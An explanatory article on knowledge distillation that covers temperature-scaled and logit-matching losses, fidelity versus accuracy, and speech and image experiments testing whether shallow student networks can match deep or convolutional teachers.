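# Distilling deep networks into simpler, more interpretable models, and when no simpler model will do

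## Teachers, students and what counts as a faithful copy

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning technique for training one model on the outputs of another. An engineer records the outputs of a trained network, the teacher, on a large number of inputs, then fits a second model, the student, to those records. Engineers adopted the technique to compress large models so that they could run on small devices. But the student can also be a decision tree or a short list of rules, so distillation has attracted people who want to understand deep networks. If a student that people can read computes the same function as the teacher, they can study the student to understand the teacher. This approach requires that a simpler model of the same function exists and that somebody can find it.

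### What a deep classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, such as the 784 pixel intensities in a small image of a handwritten digit, and gives each class a score. The hidden layers lie between the input and the scores. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without the nonlinearity, each score would be just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had. Depth is the number of hidden layers, and a shallow network has only one.

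The last layer outputs scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If a network with three classes produces the logits 5, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities.

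Anyone who has the network's weights can inspect every step of this arithmetic, but there can be too many steps to follow. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a speech model with eight hidden layers of 2,560 ReLU units, 14,000 output classes and about 85 million parameters (weights and biases together). It was a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android voice search. No one can explain a prediction by following it through that many numbers.

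This is why people want a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list the usual candidates: decision trees, rule lists, regression models, and scoring systems that add up a few points for each feature. People can generally understand these if they have few parameters, though Vidal and Ferry note that there is no consensus on what makes a model interpretable. A readable model is easier to debug, and it is easier to hold someone accountable for its decisions. Surrogates could also help scientists, because large networks can pick up structure in data that no one anticipated. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) cite medical diagnosis as a field where researchers have hoped to reveal this structure by distilling it into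 a simpler model.

### Querying the teacher and fitting the student

Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, reduces the procedure to a loop:

1. Draw a small batch of inputs.
2. Run both teacher and student on the batch.
3. Compute a loss, a number that measures how far apart the two sets of outputs are.
4. Adjust the student's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
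5. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

The inputs make up the transfer set. They need no labels, because the teacher supplies the targets, so an engineer can use any available unlabelled data or generate new inputs. The loop requires a student whose outputs vary smoothly enough with its parameters for step 4 to make sense. Other methods can fit trees and rule lists, and they can also use the teacher's outputs in place of the true labels.

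The choice of transfer set matters a great deal, as Papamakarios showed on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The teacher was an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of 30 networks, each with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, and it classified 98.67% of the test pictures correctly. The student had hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Fitted to the teacher's probabilities on the 60,000 training pictures, it reached 97.46%, hardly better than the 97.14% it reached when trained on the true labels. Fitted to the teacher's probabilities on random pixel noise, it reached 91.98%. Distillation helped most when real pictures were scarce. With a tenth of the training pictures, the student reached 94.43% when trained on the labels and 96.64% when distilled on new pictures from a generative model fitted to that same tenth.

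The idea goes back to *Model Compression*, a 2006 paper by Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil. In Papamakarios's account, they used large ensembles of many different kinds of model to label a large amount of unlabelled data, then trained a single neural network on it. Much of their effort went into obtaining suitable inputs, and they devised a method called MUNGE to generate them by combining and perturbing existing examples. Stanton and colleagues summarise the finding as being that a single shallow network could match or outperform an ensemble with thousands of simple components.

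### Two losses and a temperature

A student can be trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but on an easy task the teacher assigns nearly all of the probability to one class. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two pictures of a 2. For one, the teacher assigns a probability of one in a million to the digit 3 and one in a billion to the digit 7. For the other, these probabilities are reversed. The difference shows which 2s resemble 3s and which resemble 7s, and the student could learn from it. However, probabilities this close to zero barely affect a loss computed on probabilities.

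Caruana and his collaborators got round this by fitting logits, where a ratio of a thousand to one becomes a gap of about 6.9. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logit for class i and zᵢ for the student's. The loss on one input is then the squared error

½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)².

A one-hidden-layer speech recogniser of 2014 learned from its deep teacher in this way.

Hinton and colleagues kept the probabilities and softened them. They divided every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

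pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T),

and likewise qᵢ for the student, with the same T. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Once training is over, the student runs at T = 1. For the logits 5, 2 and 0, a temperature of 4 gives probabilities of 0.569, 0.269 and 0.163. The order of the classes is unchanged, but the third class has gone from well under one per cent to about a sixth.

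The temperature affects how strongly training corrects a student's errors. Suppose a student has logits 5, 2 and −3, and is right on the first two classes but badly off on the third. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. For the third logit, this is about −0.006 at T = 1, which gives almost no correction. At T = 4, after multiplication by T² to put the two temperatures on a common scale, it is about −0.31, roughly fifty times larger. Squared error on the logits gives −3 for the same logit.

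As T grows the two losses converge, up to a constant factor. When x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. At a high temperature every zᵢ/T is small, and if the N logits for an input average zero, the sum in the denominator of the softmax is close to N. The student's probability is then roughly (1 + zᵢ/T)/N and the teacher's (1 + vᵢ/T)/N. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by T leaves

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²),

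which is the derivative of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)² times a constant. The zero average has to hold for student and teacher separately on every input. It is a real condition, since softmax is blind to a constant added to all the logits and squared error is not. The factor 1/T² also explains a detail of practice: engineers who mix the distillation loss with an ordinary loss on the true labels multiply the former by T², so that changing the temperature does not upset the balance between them.

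At moderate temperatures, cross-entropy largely ignores errors on very negative logits, while squared error counts them as heavily as any others. Which loss is better depends on the student. In the MNIST experiments of Hinton and colleagues, students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, presumably because a student that small cannot fit everything and does better when it largely ignores the least likely classes.

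Their main MNIST result made distillation famous. A teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, trained with heavy regularisation (measures against fitting chance features of the training data) and on slightly shifted copies of the images, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units a layer, trained without regularisation or shifted images, made 146. The same smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20, although its transfer set contained no shifted images. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for that class was far too low, and it missed only 14 after they raised the bias. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

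The same paper reports a speech experiment in which the student was no smaller than a single network in the teacher. The teacher, an average of ten 85-million-parameter networks, labelled 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for one such network alone. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%. Distillation would clearly save a company money on computation, but it did not make the recogniser any easier to understand.

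### Fidelity and accuracy

All of these figures measure accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model gives the true label. Someone who wants to understand the teacher needs to know the student's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes gains accuracy but loses fidelity, and those mistakes may be what an auditor is looking for.

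Accuracy constrains fidelity only loosely. The MNIST test set has 10,000 pictures. A teacher with 67 errors and a distilled student with 74 could disagree on as few as 7 pictures, if the student repeats all of the teacher's errors, or as many as 141, if they never fail on the same picture. The undistilled network, with 146 errors, could disagree with the teacher on 79 to 213. These ranges overlap, so the error counts alone do not prove that the distilled network was more faithful, though it probably was.

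Stanton and colleagues therefore measure fidelity directly, in two ways. The first is agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher rank the same class first. This measure is simple but rather coarse. If the teacher's logits are 5, 2 and 0 and the student's are 2.1, 2 and 0, the two count as agreeing, even though the teacher gives the top class a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.49. The second, finer measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ), which takes every class into account and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

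High agreement can also arise without any copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. It would be absurd to call the middle model a better distillation of the strongest. As a control, they propose distilling another student from a different teacher by the same procedure, then measuring how well it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees as well as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence, and a reader can learn little from it about that particular teacher.

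Vidal and Ferry distinguish empirical surrogates, which agree with the teacher on a finite set of inputs, from faithful ones, which agree with it on every input in the domain of interest. Nearly all distillation produces the empirical kind. Faithfulness is a far stronger requirement, and even checking it can be hard. Comparing two decision trees takes time polynomial in their size, but deciding whether one tree computes the same function as an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Papamakarios takes the pragmatic view that a much simpler student cannot be expected to match its teacher everywhere, and that a match in the region of interest is enough. For a network that classifies digits, that region is a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of 784 pixels. This standard is sensible if the model will only ever be shown digits, but less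 satisfactory for someone who wants to know how the network will behave on unforeseen inputs.

### Four ways to be without a simpler model

In principle, a shallow student can match the logits of any deep ReLU teacher to within any margin of error across a closed and bounded set of inputs. Those logits are continuous functions of the input. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on such a set as closely as desired, provided that it has enough hidden units and a non-polynomial nonlinearity, such as ReLU.

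The catch is in "enough". The theorem guarantees a finite width and puts no useful limit on it, so the hidden layer might need a few hundred units or more than any computer could store. Nor does it supply a way of finding the weights, or any guarantee outside the chosen region. A shallow network of enormous width would hardly be simple in any sense that helps a reader. A simpler surrogate can thus be missing in four different ways:

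1. No model of the allowed size computes the teacher's function, even approximately.
2. Such a model exists, but training does not find it.
3. Training finds a model that matches the teacher on some inputs and departs from it on others.
4. A model matches the teacher but is no easier to read.

The nine cases that follow are sorted by these four, and some fall under more than one.

It is hard to tell why a student fails to match its teacher, because most causes look alike from the outside. A poor student does not prove that no good one exists. Proving that requires a mathematical argument about every model of the given size. The clearest evidence that training is at fault comes from students with the same architecture as their teacher, since the teacher's own weights would give them a perfect match. Stanton and colleagues look for optimisation failures on the transfer set, where a badly trained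 student already disagrees with its teacher. If the student matches there but disagrees on fresh inputs, they call the problem identifiability, meaning that the transfer set did not contain enough to tell a faithful student from an unfaithful one. More or better-chosen queries might fix that, unless, as some critics of surrogates hold, any model simpler than the teacher must err somewhere.

An exact copy of a model can be just as hard to understand as the original. Vidal and Schiffer's "born-again trees" algorithm turns an ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree that gives the same output on every input, but that tree may still be too large for anyone to follow. Similarly, the well-known MNIST student, with two hidden layers of 800 units, has about 1.3 million weights compared with its teacher's 2.4 million, but is no easier for a person to read.

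## Speech recognition: a one-hidden-layer student that kept up

The smaller MNIST student had fewer units than its teacher but just as many layers. A student with one hidden layer is a more drastic simplification, because every hidden unit takes the input directly rather than the results of an earlier layer. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana trained students of this kind to recognise speech sounds, and some made about as few errors as networks with three or four hidden layers. They wanted to know why deep networks usually do better than shallow ones. A deep network may be able to represent functions that a shallow one of the same size cannot, or it may only be easier to train.

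### The task and the networks

The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of about five hours of read American English. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) reports in *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* that 630 speakers read ten sentences each and that the transcriptions were verified by hand. Ba and Caruana trained on 462 speakers and tested on the 24 speakers of the core test set. According to LDC's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, the core set has 192 sentences, which comes to roughly 7,000 speech sounds.

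A recogniser of this type works on short overlapping stretches of sound called frames. Each frame lasted 25 milliseconds, and a new one began every 10 milliseconds. Ba and Caruana described each frame by 41 numbers (the strength of the sound in 40 frequency bands, plus the frame's energy) and added the first and second rates of change of each, for a total of 123. The network received each frame with the seven before and the seven after it, so it had 15 × 123 = 1,845 inputs. It had 183 outputs, three for each of 61 phonemes, because a phoneme sounds different at its beginning, middle and end.

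A decoder then turned the frame-by-frame scores into a sequence of phones, which Ba and Caruana grouped into 39 classes for scoring. They measured the phone error rate, for which *BabAR* (2026), a paper on young children's speech, gives the usual formula:

100 × (I + D + S) / N.

I, D and S count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to line the output up with the correct transcription, and N is the number of phones in that transcription.

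The deep network in the comparison had three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units. A stronger network added a convolutional layer and a pooling step below these three layers. The convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the input, and the pooling step summarises neighbouring positions. The teacher was an ensemble of nine such convolutional networks, which differed in their training data and the size of their convolutional filters. Ba and Caruana averaged the nine sets of logits and trained the students to match the average under squared error. They had no unlabelled speech of the same kind, so they used the 1.1 million training frames, without their labels, as the transfer set.

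### The linear bottleneck

A shallow network needs a very wide hidden layer to have as many parameters as a deep one. The weights from D inputs to H hidden units form a matrix W with H rows and D columns. With 1,845 inputs, W has 14.8 million entries for 8,000 hidden units and 738 million for 400,000. Ba and Caruana found that training took several weeks on a graphics processor, partly because the matrix multiplication was so large and partly because many weights were highly correlated, which slows gradient descent.

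They therefore replaced W with a product of two thinner matrices, UV. The matrix V turns the 1,845 inputs into 250 weighted sums, and U turns those sums into the inputs of the ReLU units. Together, U and V have about 2.5 million weights for 8,000 hidden units and about 100 million for 400,000. With this change, the shallow students trained in one to two hours, compared with eight to twelve for the deep networks.

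The 250 linear units do not make the network deeper. No nonlinearity stands between V and U, so multiplying the two matrices after training removes the linear units and leaves an ordinary network with one hidden layer and exactly the same outputs. If anything, the bottleneck makes the network less powerful, because every hidden unit has to work from the same 250 weighted sums, whereas an unrestricted W could let the units respond to the input in up to 1,845 independent directions. Ba and Caruana at first claimed that the bottleneck left the network's power unchanged, but corrected this after a reviewer objected in one of the published NIPS reviews of *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* The loss was probably small here, since preliminary experiments showed little benefit from more than 250 linear units.

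### The error rates

Ba and Caruana reported these results on the core test set:

| Model | Training targets | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | true labels | about 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 units | true labels | about 100 million | 23.0% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | true labels | about 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | true labels | about 12 million | 21.9% |
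| Single convolutional network | true labels | about 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks (the teacher) | true labels | about 125 million | 18.5% |
| Student, 8,000 units | teacher's logits | about 12 million | 21.6% |
| Student, 400,000 units | teacher's logits | about 180 million | 20.0% |

Making a shallow network wider did not help when it was trained on the labels. Training the 400,000-unit network on the teacher's outputs instead improved it by 3.6 percentage points, with the same architecture and no additional speech data. The small student did slightly better than the three-hidden-layer network, and the large student came within half a point of the single convolutional network.

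The parameter counts are rough. The table lists 12 million for the 8,000-unit student, but the layer sizes give about 3.9 million weights with the bottleneck in place and about 16.2 million once U and V are multiplied together. Neither figure is far enough above the deep network's 12 million for a large size advantage to explain the student's success.

### Why a teacher's outputs are easier to learn from

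It seems odd that a network should learn more from another network's guesses than from the correct answers. Ba and Caruana suggest four reasons:

- Some labels are wrong, and the teacher may correct them. In a draft of the paper that included the image experiment, they blamed an automatic alignment procedure for mislabelled frames in TIMIT.
- In some regions of the input, the true probabilities of the classes may vary in a way that is too complicated to learn from the available examples. The teacher's outputs there may be simpler.
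- A label marks one of the 183 outputs as correct and treats the other 182 as equally wrong. The teacher's scores also tell the student which wrong answers were nearly right and which frames were hard.
- A label may depend on information that the network never receives, such as speech outside its 15 frames. The teacher had only those frames to go on, so its outputs are a function of what the student can use.

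They regard all four as forms of regularisation. In their training curves, an 8,000-unit network trained on labels soon began to overfit, getting worse on new speech as training went on. It did so even with dropout, a common remedy that switches off units at random during training. The student of the same size showed little sign of overfitting, even without dropout. Urban, Geras and colleagues later found in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) that dropout made students consistently worse on an image task, which fits the idea that the teacher already supplies the regularisation.

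Ba and Caruana did not test the explanations one by one, and a NIPS reviewer complained that some would have been easy to test. Another reviewer asked whether softened labels would work as well without a teacher, for example with 0.95 on the correct class and the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other 182. Ba and Caruana replied that they had tried soft targets of this sort and got much worse results. They gave no figures, but this is some of the best evidence on the question. It suggests that the benefit comes from how the teacher divides the probability among the wrong classes, the third explanation in the list, and not simply from softening the labels. Urban and colleagues, including Caruana, still wrote that the reason for the benefit was not well understood.

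Ba and Caruana also tried training the student with squared error on the probabilities and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but matching logits worked better than either. Besides the point about tiny probabilities, they argue that logits preserve information that probabilities lose. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10, even though the teacher arrived at them differently. A student trained on logits has to reproduce that difference. This may help it learn the teacher's internal workings, but it means the student also has to fit something that has no effect on the teacher's predictions.

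### Whether the student had run out of capacity

Ba and Caruana tested whether the shallow students were too small by training them on teachers of varying accuracy. The students had 8,000 and 160,000 hidden units, and the teachers' accuracy on a separate development set ranged from about 78% to 83%. A student that had reached its capacity would stop improving as its teachers got better, but both students' accuracy rose roughly in step with the teacher's. With a better teacher, the 8,000-unit student did about as well as the larger one had done with a weaker teacher. Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks were limited mainly by the procedures for training and regularising them.

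This is decent evidence that the small student had capacity to spare, at least up to the accuracy of the best available teacher. However, the larger student always did better on the same targets, so size made some difference. The extra size could have helped by making good weights easier to find, even if the smaller network was capable of the same accuracy.

Ba and Caruana also varied the student's size while keeping the ensemble as teacher. Accuracy stopped rising at around 100 million parameters, when it was close to a single convolutional network's but still below the ensemble's. If the student had only lacked hidden units, adding more should have kept improving it. They attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled speech. Their transfer set consisted of the same frames used to train the teacher, where the teacher was most likely to have overfitted, so its outputs on them were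 a poor guide to its behaviour on new speech.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Ba and Caruana do not report how closely the student fits the teacher on the transfer set, so no one can apply Stanton and colleagues' check for an optimisation failure. A gap alone is also weak evidence that the student lacks capacity, because students often fail to match even teachers of the same size and shape.

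### Did the function need depth?

Ba and Caruana argue that if a shallow network can mimic a deep one of equal size with high fidelity, the function learned by "that deep net" does not have to be deep. The word "that" came from a reviewer, who worried that readers would otherwise take the sentence as a claim about deep networks in general. The inference is sound, but the experiment does not quite show that a shallow network of equal size can mimic the deep one with high fidelity.

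The shallow student and the three-hidden-layer network had similar error rates, but the student had learned from an ensemble with an error rate of 18.5%, while the deep network had learned from labels. A fairer comparison would train both on the ensemble's outputs. The deep network would probably improve too. When Hinton and colleagues distilled an ensemble into an eight-hidden-layer speech network, it labelled more frames correctly and its word error rate fell from 10.9% to 10.7%. The table therefore doesn't show whether shallow networks learn as well as deep ones from the same teacher. It does show that a network with one hidden layer can reach an error rate of 21.6%, or 20.0% if it is large enough, and the training method doesn't affect that conclusion.

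Similar error rates also do not establish fidelity. The student was meant to compute the same function as the ensemble, but the best student's error rate was still 1.5 points higher. It did equal some other networks, but they were not its teachers, and Ba and Caruana do not report how often any two of their models agreed. The error rate is also measured only after a decoder has processed the network's outputs. In *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017) often saw shallow and deep models with very similar frame-by-frame losses but different recognition error rates, sometimes by a wide margin. Error rates are therefore an unreliable guide to whether two networks behave alike on individual frames.

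Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. On about 7,000 phones, the small student's lead of 0.3 points over the three-hidden-layer network is about twenty errors. In the first draft by Ba and Caruana (2013), which covered only TIMIT, the small student and the deep network both had an error rate of 21.6%, and the large student had 19.5% rather than 20.0%. It is safer to call the small student and the deep network equal than to say that the student did better.

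May and colleagues provide independent evidence that this level of accuracy does not require depth. Their shallow models were kernel approximations, in effect networks with one very wide hidden layer of cosine units. They drew the weights into the hidden units at random, kept the most useful units, and trained only the output weights. With 200,000 units and no teacher, their best shallow model had a phone error rate of 20.4% on TIMIT, compared with 20.5% for their best network with four hidden layers. In an earlier comparison on the same data, the shallow model was 0.8 points behind, so better training methods closed the gap, much as Ba and Caruana had predicted. May and colleagues used different input features, so their error rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. On three larger speech datasets, with 21 to 45 hours of training speech each, their shallow and deep models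 were within half a point of each other.

These larger datasets partly address another worry among the NIPS reviewers, that deep networks might gain more from additional data and that TIMIT was too small to show it. Ba and Caruana admitted that they could not be sure. Today's phone recognisers learn from far more speech. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* (2026) describes models that start from 60,000 hours or more of unlabelled recordings. According to *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025), wav2vec 2.0, one of the standard architectures, has seven blocks of convolutions followed by a transformer. A result with three hours of training speech is weak evidence about whether a shallow student could keep up with these models. TIMIT was also a favourable case because the inputs were frequency bands that engineers had designed for speech, so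 much of the processing that a deep network's lower layers might do on raw data was already done. Ba and Caruana's image students, by contrast, needed a convolutional layer.

Even a perfect shallow copy would have been of limited use for understanding the teacher. The 400,000-unit student had about 180 million parameters, more than the nine networks in the ensemble combined. It was simpler in that a parallel computer could run it in two or three steps, but a person would still have to make sense of 400,000 units, each responding to its own mixture of 1,845 inputs.

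## Image recognition: where shallow students fell behind

Ba and Caruana's method worked less well on raw pixels than on speech, where the students received inputs that engineers had designed for the task. For the pixel experiments they used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. The set has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Unlabelled pictures were plentiful this time, because CIFAR-10 is a subset of a collection of 80 million tiny images. The transfer set combined the 50,000 training pictures with a million others from that collection.

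In preliminary experiments, networks without convolution did badly at every depth. Ba and Caruana therefore gave the student one convolutional layer and a pooling step, followed by a linear bottleneck and 30,000 ReLU units. This student had two nonlinear layers, so it was not as shallow as the one in the speech experiment. Its teacher was an ensemble of four networks, each with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer (in which every unit takes input from every unit below).

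The student misclassified 14.2% of the test pictures, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble and 12.0% for a single teacher network. A student of the same form trained on the true labels misclassified 21.8%, so distillation removed about a third of the errors. But the student was still less accurate than the single teacher, even though it had about 70 million parameters, more than thirty times the 2.1 million that Urban and colleagues report for the teacher. (The 2014 draft by Ba and Caruana gives about 35,000 for the teacher, which is too low, since the teacher's fully connected layer alone needs more than 100,000 weights.)

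### A stronger teacher and a thorough search

Two years later, Urban and colleagues used the same images to test whether a shallow student could match a deep convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. They concluded that it could not. Their abstract begins "Yes, they do," in answer to the paper's title, "Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?"

The researchers began by building better teachers. They trained 129 networks with different settings, each with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers. The best one classified 92.78% of the test pictures correctly. An ensemble of 16, with 83.4 million parameters in total, reached 93.8% and became the teacher. The researchers set aside 10,000 of the training pictures to compare settings and made the transfer set from the other 40,000 by mirroring pictures at random, cropping and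 rescaling them, and shifting their colours. They generated enough altered pictures for 160 passes through the training set and stored the ensemble's average logits for each, so that every student learned from the same examples in the same order.

The students had 1, 3.16, 10 or 31.6 million parameters. Some had one to five hidden layers and no convolution. Others had one to four convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of ReLU units.

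A shallow student might fail only because the experimenter chose a bad learning rate or made one layer too narrow. Urban and colleagues therefore searched for good settings with Bayesian optimisation. In this method, a program fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose promising untried settings, trains a network with them and updates the model. For the students, the search covered the initial learning rate, the momentum (how far earlier steps carry over into the next one), the scale of the inputs and initial weights, and the widths of the layers.

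These were the best accuracies at 31.6 million parameters:

| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No convolution, one hidden layer | 70.2% |
| No convolution, two hidden layers | 74.3% |
| One convolutional layer | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 92.6% |

Extra parameters did not make up for missing layers. A student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters reached 87.7% accuracy, slightly less than the 87.9% of a student with two convolutional layers and only 1 million parameters. Adding layers also did not make up for a lack of convolution, since students without it did worse with three hidden layers (73.9%) or five (71.5%) than with two.

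Distillation still helped every kind of student tested. At 10 million parameters, it raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.3% for the network with one convolutional layer, and from 91.75% to 92.6% for the network with four. The best students came within 0.2 points of the best single teacher network with half as many convolutional layers as the teachers. So students could be somewhat shallower than their teachers but still needed most of the convolution.

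### What a convolutional layer supplies

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with restrictions on its weights. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with a picture of two rows and three columns. Number the pixels x₁ to x₃ along the top row and x₄ to x₆ along the bottom. A filter with four weights, f₁ to f₄, covers a 2 × 2 square and fits in two positions, so it produces two outputs:

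f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + f₃x₄ + f₄x₅

f₁x₂ + f₂x₃ + f₃x₅ + f₄x₆

A fully connected layer with two outputs would have twelve independent weights here. The convolution sets four of them to zero because each output depends only on neighbouring pixels, a restriction called local connectivity. The other eight weights use only four values because both outputs apply the same filter, a restriction called weight sharing.

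The reduction in weights is much larger on real pictures. A 5 × 5 filter on a CIFAR-10 picture has 75 weights, 25 for each colour. Applying it at every pixel gives 1,024 outputs. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs has 1,024 × 3,072 weights, or about 3.1 million.

Weight sharing also makes a network's responses move with an object. If a cat moves three pixels to the left, so do the outputs of the filters that respond to its ears, apart from effects at the edges. Pooling then makes the network less sensitive to small movements. A fully connected network has to learn separately that an ear in one place and an ear in another are evidence for the same class. Weight sharing makes better use of the training pictures because every position in a picture provides an example for the same few weights. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, estimate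 that weight sharing multiplies the number of examples per weight by several thousand in the lower layers.

Convolution does not enlarge the set of functions that a network can compute. Lin and colleagues point out that a trained convolutional network can be turned into a fully connected one of the same accuracy by writing out its filters as full weight matrices. But the resulting network can be very large. In the search by Urban and colleagues, students with one convolutional layer had at least 40 filters. Writing out 40 filters in full would take about 126 million weights, nearly all of them zero, which is four times as many as any student was allowed. This direct copy was therefore too large for the search, though a smaller fully connected network might do the same job in some other way.

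### Convolution and depth pulled apart

The convolutional students had an additional layer of ReLU units, so the student with one convolutional layer is best compared with the non-convolutional student that had two hidden layers. With 31.6 million parameters each, the convolutional student reached 87.7% and the non-convolutional one 74.3%. This 13.4-point gap reflects the benefit of both convolution and pooling at equal depth, because only the convolutional students had pooling. Going from one convolutional layer to four added another 4.9 points.

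The two effects do not simply add up, because depth lets units in a convolutional network depend on larger parts of the image. A unit in the first convolutional layer depends on a patch five pixels wide. If a pooling step then halves the resolution, a unit in the second layer depends on a patch about 14 pixels wide, large enough for part of an animal and not just an edge. A fully connected network does not gain this from depth, because every unit in its first layer already depends on the whole image.

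Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated the ingredients further. He started with a deep network of eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by one fully connected hidden layer, and neither with pooling. He then removed the weight sharing but kept the local connections, and finally connected every unit to every unit in the layer below. No teacher was involved. After 4,000 passes through the training data, the networks had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

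| Connections | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| Local, with shared weights | 89.79% (1.45 million parameters) | 87.05% (138 million) |
| Local, with separate weights | 86.07% (3.42 million) | 85.86% (147 million) |
| Full | 63.62% (256 million) | 78.63% (256 million) |

Removing weight sharing lowered the shallow network's accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing local connections as well lowered it by another 7.2. In the deep network, the corresponding drops were 3.7 and 22.5 points. Most of the benefit of convolution therefore seems to come from its local connections. However, Neyshabur trained the networks on altered copies of the pictures, from which they may have learned some of what weight sharing would otherwise have provided.

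Depth mattered less than in the experiments of Urban and colleagues. With shared weights, the deep network led the shallow one by only 2.7 points, and the fully connected deep network was much worse than its shallow counterpart. But the shallow convolutional network had almost a hundred times as many parameters as the deep one, and it needed the long training, since after 400 passes it was 4.7 points behind. Neyshabur concludes that depth mainly saves memory and computation. This is compatible with Urban and colleagues' result, because when two networks have the same number of parameters, the one that uses them more efficiently will be more accurate.

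### How much the failure proves

In the speech experiment, the student and teacher had similar error rates, which left open whether they behaved alike. A large difference in accuracy, however, shows that they did not. Here, the student with one hidden layer classified 70.2% of the test pictures correctly and the teacher ensemble 93.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 23.6% of the pictures, even if the student repeated all of the teacher's mistakes. That student was not a faithful copy. The student with four convolutional layers reached 92.6% and could have disagreed with the ensemble on anywhere from 1.2% to 13.6% of the pictures. Urban and colleagues measured accuracy but not agreement, so it is unclear whether their successful students copied the teacher closely or only classified pictures about as accurately.

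It is also unclear why the shallow students failed, because Urban and colleagues, like Ba and Caruana before them, do not report how closely the students matched the teacher on the transfer set. One plausible reason is a shortage of pictures. Every picture in the transfer set was a variation on one of the same 40,000, whereas Ba and Caruana had added a million others. Fully connected networks seem to need especially large numbers of examples. Bachmann and colleagues trained such networks on up to 12 million labelled pictures and estimated that the best use of ten times as much computation is to train on about 4.5 times as many pictures with only 2.2 times as many parameters. They used labels and no teacher, so their estimates may not apply to distillation. Still, a million new pictures might have helped the fully connected students more than further tuning did. Ba and Caruana had planned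 to label all 80 million tiny images with a teacher to train students without any convolution.

Urban and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a shallow network with no convolution and at most 100 million parameters could ever match a convolutional one. They had begun to train students of that size, and their early results suggested that the fully connected ones might not gain much. Their forecast is reasonable, but experiments on a few sizes can't test the universal approximation theorem, which allows any finite width.

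Even a thorough search covers only the training methods that somebody thought to include, so its best result may not be the limit for that kind of network. Ba and Caruana's student, with one convolutional layer and 70 million parameters, reached 85.8% accuracy. Urban and colleagues later got 86.3% from a student with one convolutional layer and 3.16 million parameters by using a better teacher, training on altered pictures and searching for good settings.

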